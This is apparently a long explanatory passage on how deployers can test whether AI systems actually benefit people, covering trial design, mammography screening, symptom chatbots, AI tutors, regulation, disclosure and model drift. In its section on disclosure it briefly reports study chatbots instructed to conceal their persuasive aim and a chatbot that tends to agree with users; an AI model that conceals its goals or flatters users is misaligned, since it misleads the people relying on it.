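A tablet's ingredients stay the same from year to year, but a supplier can update a model overnight, and a hospital can buy a new scanner or start treating a different population. A trial of one version in one place is therefore weaker evidence about the next version or place. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations help people keep control of a system, which clinical validation alone can't guarantee. But explanations help only if somebody notices what they reveal, and the clinicians who saw a biased model highlight bone density mostly followed the model anyway. Retesting after each important change is slower but more dependable.

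Reading a model can also be safer than trying it out. Researchers found the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma by reading its rules. A trial would have exposed the mistake too, but only after a hospital had sent some asthma patients home. This is a good reason to want a readable model before a trial, even if you think the trial results should decide whether the model is used.

A trial also measures average effects. If a treatment tool helps 12 patients in 100 and harms four, the average result is good but doesn't identify the four. An explanation might let a doctor see that her patient is unlike the others, although the experiments on explanations give only weak evidence that doctors do this.

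People judged by the system are also owed reasons. A trial might show that a lender's model reduces defaults, but a refused applicant still wouldn't know whether the missed payment on her file was hers. Unlike a patient offered a tablet, she also can't decline to be scored. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial, partly so that they and their patients can make an informed choice. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions. Those explanations would need the same checks as the reasons in a lender's refusal letter.

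*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends preferring readable models to more accurate ones, which has been called a "lethal prejudice", on the grounds that clinicians may refuse to use a black box and patients would then get no benefit from it. Suppose doctors are right in 75 of 100 cases by themselves, a black-box model in 90 and a glass-box model in 87. If doctors follow the black box in a random half of cases, they will be right in about 82. If they follow the glass box in a random four-fifths, they will be right in about 85. The argument depends on doctors following the glass box more often. In the bike-rental experiment, seeing a model's curves barely affected whether people chose to use it, so a hospital should measure how often its doctors follow each model before choosing the less accurate one.

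These replies don't all apply to every system. A radiologist who uses AI to find suspicious areas can still look at the scan and give her own reasons, whereas a lender that refuses people automatically has no reasons except those behind the model's output. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and likewise finds a compelling case against black boxes that act alone, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Where the model effectively makes the decision about a person, the deployer needs both a trial and an explanation, because neither can replace the other.

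### Why an accurate alert may help few patients

Testing a model on new patients usually measures its accuracy, which is only one step towards a benefit. Suppose 20 of 1,000 hospital patients will fall seriously ill. An alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly flags 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. Staff act on half of the true alerts, or 8, and treatment prevents a quarter of the harm to those patients.

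patients who benefit = 20 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 2

Improving the model may be the least useful way to raise that number.

| Change | Patients who benefit |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Sensitivity rises from 80% to 95% | 2.4 |
| Staff act on every true alert | 4 |
| Treatment prevents half of the harm | 4 |

Only one alert in seven is correct, which may be why staff ignore so many. If staff also treat half of the 98 patients who were never going to fall ill, and treatment seriously harms one person in 50, about one patient will be seriously harmed and two will benefit. The alert may have helped fewer people than that, because doctors might have spotted four of the eight correctly flagged patients they treated just as early without it. It would then have helped one person and harmed about one, so the model would have brought roughly no net benefit, even though its accuracy figures look good.

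### Planning a trial

The deployer should first write down who is meant to benefit, since this may not be the person using the system. When a school buys an AI assistant for teachers, students are supposed to benefit too. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes one of the first randomised trials of AI in teaching, in which students felt less motivated when their teachers had an AI assistant. According to FutureEd, students whose teachers were weaker before the experiment also scored lower on standardised final exams. A survey of how much time teachers saved would have missed both effects.

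Evidence of benefit should measure an outcome that the AI can't produce by itself. The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades* describes a study of 319 university courses that linked AI to a 13-percentage-point rise in the share of A grades. The increase came from homework, not exams, so the grades were a poor measure of what students had learned.

A lender has a different problem, because it can improve its results just by refusing more people. Suppose it tests a new model on half of its applicants.

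| | Usual process | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 800 | 700 |
| Borrowers who fall into arrears within a year | 80 (10%) | 56 (8%) |
| Borrowers who keep up their payments | 720 | 644 |

The arrears rate falls from 10% to 8%. With the model, 24 fewer applicants have a debt they can't manage, but 76 fewer have a loan they are repaying. The lender should therefore count outcomes for everyone who applied, including the people it refused.

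The comparison group should get the usual service, because that is what the system would replace. A symptom checker has to help people more than an internet search and a call to a relative would, and a hospital ward alert has to improve on the care that experienced nurses give without it.

Next comes the unit to randomise. Assigning individual patients by chance needs the fewest people. But a doctor who sees alerts for half of her patients may start looking for the same signs in the rest, which would hide the benefit. The hospital can avoid this by randomising doctors or wards. It then needs more patients, because people on the same ward tend to have similar results. The required number grows by a factor of

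1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per doctor or ward and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between those groups. With 50 patients per doctor and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the trial has to be twice as large.

To calculate the basic number, the deployer needs the outcome rate under the usual service, p₁, and the rate it hopes to reach, p₂.

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

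The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 people in each group, and a fall from 10% to 9% takes about 13,500. Randomising doctors, as above, raises the first figure to 6,400. The hospital alert is meant to reduce serious harm from 20 patients in 1,000 to 18, and detecting that would take roughly 73,000 patients per group. Few hospitals can run such a trial alone, so most would have to join others or use an outcome that occurs more often, such as hours until treatment.

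Before seeing any results, the deployer should also decide which harms and subgroups it will examine, and publish the plan. Someone who checks 20 subgroups for an effect that doesn't exist will find about one "significant" result by chance. *Let's Chat*, a trial of simple chatbot messages to university students, found that the messages raised final grades by similar amounts in most groups. The exception was women in a microeconomics course. Those who got the messages had grades seven percentage points higher than those who didn't. Unless the researchers had predicted this difference, it should be tested in a second trial before anyone designs a programme around it.

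Before exposing patients to any risk, the hospital can run the model for a few weeks with its outputs hidden from staff to check its accuracy on current cases. It should also decide in advance how much harm would end the trial and who has the authority to end it.

### When random assignment is impossible

Sometimes an organisation can't withhold a system from a comparison group, because a law entitles everyone to the same service or because it installed the system everywhere years ago. If a council can't install new software in all its offices at once, it can draw lots for the order and use the offices still waiting as the comparison group. If everyone already has access, the council can offer training to a random half. Comparing the two halves then measures what the extra use achieves, provided the training changes how much people use the system.

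Without a lottery, a deployer can compare changes over time. Suppose a lender's arrears fall from 6.0% to 5.0% in branches that adopt a model, and from 6.2% to 5.6% in branches that don't. The model then accounts for at most 0.4 percentage points of the fall, assuming both sets of branches would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The lender can partly check that assumption by looking at earlier years.

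Comparing people who chose to use a tool with people who didn't gives much weaker evidence of benefit. Macmillan Learning, which sells an AI tutor, studied 72 courses to see whether students who used the tutor regularly got better grades. Students who do optional practice every week are probably more diligent to begin with, and would get better grades even if the tutor didn't help.

A cut-off score can provide a fairer comparison. Wisconsin's public schools use a statewide early warning system that predicts which pupils will drop out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of data from the system and found that it sorted pupils accurately by risk. To test whether the system also helped pupils, the study compared those just on either side of the cut-offs for its risk labels, who were almost alike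 except for the label. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the results were also consistent with no effect.

They also argued that officials could target help just as efficiently by looking only at pupils' schools and districts, without scoring anyone individually. A later study, *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), used data on long-term unemployment in Germany to compare improving predictions with expanding the capacity to help people, and found that expanding capacity often did more good. In both cases, as with the hospital alert, money spent on the response may achieve more than money spent on the model.

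### Mammograms, symptoms and doctors' decisions

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, is the best recent example of AI justified by results. Its main results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10, then one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

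Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported method found 29% more cancers and reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers, many of which screening should have caught, as their main outcome. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan.

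| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish the reduction that AusDoc's headline reports. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the rate with AI-supported screening was no more than 20% higher, and 18% is just inside that limit. That result is still valuable because radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The higher sensitivity with AI is also unlikely to be due to chance. Establishing these results didn't require knowing how the AI arrived at its scores. It will take many more years to find out whether fewer women die.

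Chatbots that advise the public about symptoms have a much weaker record. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so these models are now old.

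| A relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model received the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| When the model talked to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for people with one. All four groups chose the correct course of action about 43% of the time.

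The table shows where the benefit was lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

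These three models already named a relevant condition over 90% of the time when they had the full facts, so newer models' greater medical knowledge could add little by itself. A model that asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation might do far better, and repeating the trial could show whether it does. The repeat would need human participants, because when Bean and colleagues replaced them with language models, the simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

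Trials have given more encouraging results for clinicians' decisions than for patients' health. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 doctors to answer questions about managing written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians used an AI tool that Penda had developed with OpenAI's help. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

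The fall in errors still has value. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so even a real improvement in care would change few answers to that question. But a hospital that wants to claim the system makes patients healthier needs a larger trial, or one with sicker patients.

### Trials of AI tutors

Several large trials in education measured the same kind of outcome. They report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out pupils' scores are. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

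Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers used Gemini's tutoring feature in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year study of pupils in Tennessee who were behind in maths and practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a study assistant based on GPT-4o at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own uses of AI, and students mostly took supervised exams on paper.

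| Trial | Units assigned at random | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | 48 classrooms, 1,763 pupils | +0.26 SD (margin of error 0.03 to 0.49) |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 53 year groups in 18 schools | +0.06 to +0.08 SD per school year |
| Liu and colleagues | 30 instructors, 2,379 students | −0.37 SD within the same course; −0.29 SD overall |
| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* | Classes | +0.32 SD (margin of error 0.06 to 0.59) |

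The Sierra Leone trial was well designed in several ways. Teachers in both groups had the same training, and an outside company wrote and marked the tests. According to the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 of the pupils took part in the final round, with about 7% missing. The AI classes also got tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed a set lesson plan, so the whole gain can't be attributed to Gemini. Google updated the model after six weeks, so the result covers two versions. Google and Fab AI equate the gain to more than a year of normal progress, but pupils in poorer countries often progress slowly, and the same gain would equal less time where pupils progress faster.

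Pupils' gains also varied widely around the average, depending on their starting level. By the trial's estimates, a pupil who started one standard deviation (SD) above average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started the same distance below gained only about 0.06 SD. A school that bought the tool to help struggling pupils could therefore widen the gap between them and stronger pupils.

The struggling pupils in the Tennessee trial had access to Khanmigo, an AI tutor, every day but made little use of it. Although 96% tried it, the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages sent, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were about the same as Khan Academy produces without AI. The comparison pupils had other software and no Khan Academy, so the trial can't separate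 the effect of the tutor from the effect of the practice. Adding a third group with Khan Academy but no Khanmigo could have separated them.

The programme may still be worth buying. It costs about $15 per pupil per year, so $3,000 would cover 200 pupils for a year. The same amount might pay for a human tutor for one pupil, with a gain of perhaps 0.3 SD.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, instead called 0.14 SD "the number I want to anchor on". This is the estimated effect on pupils who take part for a full year, while the estimate of 0.06 to 0.08 SD covers every pupil assigned to the programme, including those who left partway through. A school district can't guarantee that the pupils it assigns will take part, so the lower estimate is the better guide to the effect it would get. The Sierra Leone report also gives both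 kinds of figure: 0.26 SD for all pupils in the AI classes and 0.38 SD for those who completed 12 hours.

*AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) gives good reason to doubt the Maryland result. Only about 15% of students with access used the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole loss of 0.37 SD came from the 15% who used it, each of them would have lost about 2.5 SD, enough to take an average student almost to the bottom of the class, so something else must explain most of the difference. With only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could shift the average, and instructors who knew they had an AI assistant may have taught differently. Only two instructors finished the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying one. The trial is therefore poor evidence that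 AI tutoring harms students, though it does show that making a chatbot available may achieve very little.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares two studies by one researcher. In one, an AI assistant for college students was harmful. The other found tentative evidence that a little AI-supported maths practice might help struggling middle-school pupils. Across these trials, results were better where teachers built the AI into lessons or assignments, and worse where students had to seek it out. This pattern is only a hypothesis, because the trials also differed in country, age, subject and model.

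AI models change faster than most trials can produce results. *StudentBench* (2026) deals with this by adding new AI tutors to a running experiment as they appear. Each tutor sees the student's mistakes on the first test but none of the questions on the second. The study found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. A school system could also add new tutors to a running trial, rather than start a new trial with every release.

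### Why people use and like tools that don't help them

A tool can be popular because it does work that users would have benefited from doing themselves. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier experiment in which pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams taken without it. A version that guided pupils without giving answers avoided this harm. During practice, the harmful version would have looked successful on almost any measure available to the school.

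People may also feel more capable without being so. UMass Amherst compared two sections of an economics course, one with 29 students who could use AI with guidance and one with 28 who couldn't use it. AI raised engagement and confidence but had no measurable effect on exam scores. A comparison this small would often miss an effect below about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so AI may still have affected scores. But a satisfaction survey could have suggested a benefit that the exams didn't confirm.

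Activity can also fall while quality improves. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports an experiment with more than 6,000 Tennessee pupils. Those with AI help progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of their attempts right. A supplier that counted only completed exercises would have concluded that the AI had made things worse.

High use doesn't by itself show that a system benefits people, because they may have no choice. A teacher may use an assistant every day because the school requires it, and a customer may talk to a chatbot because the bank has made its phone number hard to find. Google and Fab AI write that high use of Gemini carries "just as much promise" as the improvement in test scores. But use is weaker evidence, since the teachers had been asked to use Gemini and only the scores show that pupils learned anything.

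Usage figures help to interpret a trial. If a tool has no effect and nobody used it, the deployer should work on getting people to use it and then test it again. More user training won't help if people used the tool as intended and still gained nothing.

### What regulators require

German law has one of the clearest requirements for proof of benefit. Since 2020, doctors in Germany have been able to prescribe approved health apps, which public insurers pay for. To win a permanent place on the official list, a manufacturer must show in a comparative study that its app either has a medical benefit or improves how patients manage their treatment. An app without such proof can get a provisional place for a year, with a possible extension, while the manufacturer runs the study. The insurers' national association has objected to paying for apps that may turn out not to work, but without that income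 some small companies could not afford a trial.

Most other rules ask for less.

| Rule | What the supplier must show | What it can leave unproven |
|---|---|---|
| German health app list | A positive effect on care, compared with not using the app | Better health, if the app improves how patients manage care |
| EU medical device law | Benefits that outweigh the risks | Better health, if a diagnostic tool gives accurate results |
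| Usual US route for AI medical devices | That the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | That either device helps patients |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, adequate accuracy and human oversight | That anyone is better off |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | A credit assessment made in the consumer's interest | That the lender's model leaves consumers better off |

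A lender could comply with every rule on explanations and accuracy without finding out whether its model helps the people who apply. But requiring a randomised trial for every system, even a spelling checker, would be excessive, because it would delay useful tools and favour large companies. The evidence required should depend on how bad a failure would be and whether people could recover from it.

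| If the system fails | Example | Evidence before wide use |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices and corrects it in seconds | Suggested email replies | A short trial period and a count of errors |
| People lose time or money but can recover | Maths tutor, bank chatbot | A randomised comparison, with an outcome the tool can't influence directly |
| An organisation refuses or treats someone wrongly | Credit scoring, hospital alert | A silent run, then a randomised or staggered introduction with limits on harm |
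| Someone may die or suffer lasting injury, with no human check | Automatic diagnosis | A randomised trial of health outcomes at several sites, which an independent committee can stop |

The number of users matters too, because a trial can easily miss a rare harm. If none of 3,000 people in a trial suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. That rate could mean two injuries at a clinic with 2,000 patients, but 10,000 among the users of an app with ten million. The app's maker therefore needs a much larger trial and has to keep counting injuries after launch.

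## Publishing the evidence and keeping it current

Trial results help only people who can find and understand them, and only while the system still works as it did in the trial. Users, buyers and regulators need the same basic facts at different levels of detail.

| Fact | User | Buyer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What the system is for, and when not to rely on it | The data and staff it needs | Evidence for each advertised use |
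| People tested | Whether the test included people like them | Numbers by site, age, sex and condition | How researchers chose them, and whom they left out |
| Outcomes | What happened to 1,000 people with and without the system | Margins of error and results for each site | The trial plan and all results, including abandoned trials |
| Known failures | Warning signs, and whom to tell | Failure rates for each kind of case | Every serious incident and the supplier's response |
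| Version and date | When someone last tested this version | What has changed since | Every past version |

A hospital could post this notice on the ward for an alert like the one in the earlier example. The system and its figures are invented.

| Ward Alert 3.2 | Notice of 1 December 2026, valid until 1 June 2027 |
|---|---|
| Use | Warns nurses that an adult on a general ward may become seriously ill within 24 hours. A nurse examines the patient before anyone changes the treatment. Not for children or maternity wards. |
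| People tested | 12,400 adults in two hospitals, March to August 2026. Only 40 were on dialysis, too few to show how well the alert works for them. |
| Accuracy | In a silent run, 20 in every 1,000 patients became seriously ill. The alert flagged 16 of them and missed 4. It also flagged 98 who stayed well. |
| Benefit | Serious harm affected 18 in 1,000 patients on wards with the alert and 20 in 1,000 on wards without it. This difference could be due to chance. |
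| Known failures | Misses more patients when blood results arrive late. Gives many false alerts on the day after surgery. |
| Problems | Tell the nurse in charge, who can switch the alert off for a patient. |

A nurse can learn from this that most alerts are false and that a patient without an alert may still be in danger. The line on benefit is the one a buyer needs most, though a supplier would probably prefer to leave it out.

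### What existing documents leave out

Developers usually describe a model in a model card, a short document they publish with it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found that over 90% covered the model's structure and test scores, but only about 60% named uses to avoid. *Learning From the Best* (2026) looked at 18 cards for popular models and found that six had no section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

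A model's card also doesn't describe a product built on that model. The AI Agent Index found that only four of 30 AI agents had their own system card, and 23 had no third-party testing. Leon Staufer, who led the index's latest update, points out in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that an agent's planning, tools and memory also affect its safety. A bank that buys a chatbot therefore needs results from tests of that chatbot with the bank's documents and settings.

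The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes official summaries of the medical devices it authorises. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) checked 691 AI devices and found no study design for 323 and no demographic information about the people tested for 660. Three reported patient outcomes. In *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, Shroff (2026) described a count of 1,357 devices, of which 34 were linked to registered prospective trials and, again, only three had results on outcomes such as death or readmission. Makers may have run studies that they didn't publish, but hospitals can't use those studies to decide what to buy.

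Governments list their own AI systems in public registers. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Every register named the system and the organisation responsible, but only the US one had a field for how to appeal, and only two had a field for risks. The US register covered 21 of the 23 subjects they looked for, but its fields were on average only 54.9% complete, while Argentina's covered five and was 100% complete. Completion rate alone is a poor measure of a register, because a typical US record still has about twice as many completed fields as an Argentine one.

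Registers also miss systems. A British list of 133 records and a European list with 135 British records had only six confirmed matches, although some matches may have been missed because the lists used different names for the same system.

There is little evidence about who uses these documents. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers asked ombudsmen and civil society groups to study one system in the Dutch register, and the entry raised more questions than it answered. The underlying risk assessment contained little about evaluation. The researchers warn that merely announcing such an assessment may falsely reassure the public. A register could avoid this by linking to the results and naming someone who will answer questions.

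### The 2025 transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

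The 17-point drop exaggerates the decline in transparency. Fifty-five of the questions were new and only nine were unchanged. The mix of companies also changed, and seven submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

A high total doesn't show that a model is safe or useful. One question covers water use and another covers the company's organisation chart, while only one covers an assessment of benefits. A buyer should skip the total and look up the questions that affect its own work, such as whether the company publishes a change log, explains how it retires old versions and reports misuse.

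### Telling people that something comes from AI

The shortest disclosure is a label stating that content or advice comes from AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested how such a label affects persuasion. In July 2026, they had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and measured how much each person's support for it changed on a 100-point scale.

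| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Nearly everyone knew they were talking to AI even without the label, so it told them little. That can't be the whole explanation, because a label also made little difference in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, where it did change what people believed. Only 31% of people who read policy messages without a label thought AI had written them, compared with about 95% with the label, but the messages were about as persuasive with the label as without it. People may reasonably judge an argument by its content, whoever wrote it.

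The longer disclosure worked, but it revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its goal, which would put most people on guard. Disclosing a bank's more ordinary instruction might have a smaller effect. Even so, a notice that says "This assistant recommends our own loans first" gives a customer a reason to compare prices, unlike one that says only "You are talking to AI".

General warnings may also change opinions more than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tends to agree with its users. Explicit warnings slightly lowered users' trust in it but had limited effect on whether they followed its advice.

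Labels have a larger effect for images, where AI origin bears on whether the event shown happened. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels lowered belief in the claims an image implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share the image by 0.15 and 0.11. However, labelling only some items can make the rest more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which warnings had this effect.

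Organisations that disclose AI use may also lose trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether or not the disclosure was compulsory. It also cites a study in which detailed notices on news articles led readers to check sources more often but reduced trust and subscriptions. The extra checking helps readers, but losing subscribers gives publishers a reason to write vaguer notices. A rule that applies to every publisher would at least stop those with the vaguest notices from gaining an advantage.

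### How evidence expires

Evidence can become outdated when the supplier updates the model, as the changing hallucination rates of chatbots showed. It can also become outdated when the model stays the same. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four unchanged systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months.

| System | AUC before launch | AUC after month six | Calibration slope before launch | Slope after month six |
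|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 means that estimated risks differ between patients as much as the real risks do. A slope below 1 means that the estimates exaggerate those differences. During the first six months, the ward system's slope fell to 0.88, while its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, fell only from 0.82 to 0.81. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have noticed the problem late.

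Missing inputs and delayed data tended to increase before or alongside the loss of calibration. A hospital can see these signs immediately, but may wait weeks to learn what happened to patients. Changes in patients' demographics were only weakly related to the decline, but this evidence comes from four systems in one organisation, so such changes may matter more elsewhere. A lender that starts advertising to students, for example, should still test its model on students.

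Staff also adapt to the alerts. Nurses may respond more slowly after many false alerts, or they may come to rely on the alerts and check other patients less often. Successful alerts can also distort the figures. If a nurse acts on an alert and prevents an illness, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record because the patient stayed well. The hospital therefore has to record what staff did after each alert.

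| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model, its instructions or its data sources | Retest before users get the new version |
| Missing or late inputs rise well above their level in the original test | Repair the data, then check calibration |
| A new group of people starts using the system | Test it on that group |
| Staff suddenly accept or override many more outputs | Review a random sample of cases |
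| Someone suffers serious harm | Stop using the system for similar cases until staff find the cause |
| The date on the notice passes | Repeat the full test |

### What 300 cases without a failure prove

Suppose a bank tests a new version of its chatbot on 300 representative questions and finds no wrong answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 correct answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the bank can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, three divided by the number of questions closely approximates this limit. A single failure would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

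At 50,000 questions a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 500 wrong answers. The limit applies only to the full mix of questions, not to each subject. If the 300 questions cover ten subjects equally, each subject has 30, and 30 correct answers on mortgage charges are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% on that subject.

The test doesn't measure how well the chatbot answers kinds of question that were left out. If all 300 questions were in English, the chatbot could still fail on every question in Polish. The bank should list the kinds it didn't test in its notice. It should also add new questions to each retest, because a supplier that has seen the old ones can correct those answers without improving the rest.

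### A sepsis model that fell short

In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic's own tests at three sites gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined independent studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. All 11 combined results were below 0.76. At one large hospital, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and gave alerts during 18% of all stays.

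One likely cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order adds little. Epic had also tested the model at only a few sites. Epic's figures for its general deterioration model were closer to independent results, with an AUC of 0.80 in its own tests and 0.79 in independent ones.

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had tuned it to local data. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, an improvement on the earlier model. But when they set the alert to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis, and the alert threshold ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied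 another's threshold could have missed many patients or overwhelmed its staff.

These figures also exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original model, so publishing a failure doesn't guarantee that buyers will act on it.

### Incident reports and withdrawal

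Staff need a quick way to report mistakes, including those they caught in time. A report can draw on the records a lender keeps for appeals, and should add any harm that followed. A rise in reports may mean staff have become better at reporting, so the deployer should compare the number of reports with the number of uses and with a random sample of cases.

Voluntary and official reports both miss problems. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. For 22 of those 43, they found no matching report in either the FDA's incident database or a collection of European safety notices. Half the recalls came more than 458 days after approval, so a hospital can't rely on recalls for early warning. The most commonly reported problem was that people used a device differently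 from how its maker expected, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

Makers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. This difference may not be due to the studies, because devices that combine software with hardware also had far more recalls than software alone. After Ren and colleagues allowed for such differences between devices, the link between having a study and fewer recalls was too uncertain to establish.

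The deployer should set its conditions for withdrawal before launch, when it has less to lose by being strict. The hospital might suspend Ward Alert if it catches fewer than 70 of the next 100 patients who fall seriously ill. An alert that catches 80% of such patients on average would usually catch between 72 and 88 out of 100, so a result below 70 is unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital should also stop using the alert if the supplier can't identify the version in use, or if a larger trial finds no benefit. Nurses have to keep practising their usual checks so that the ward can manage without the alert.

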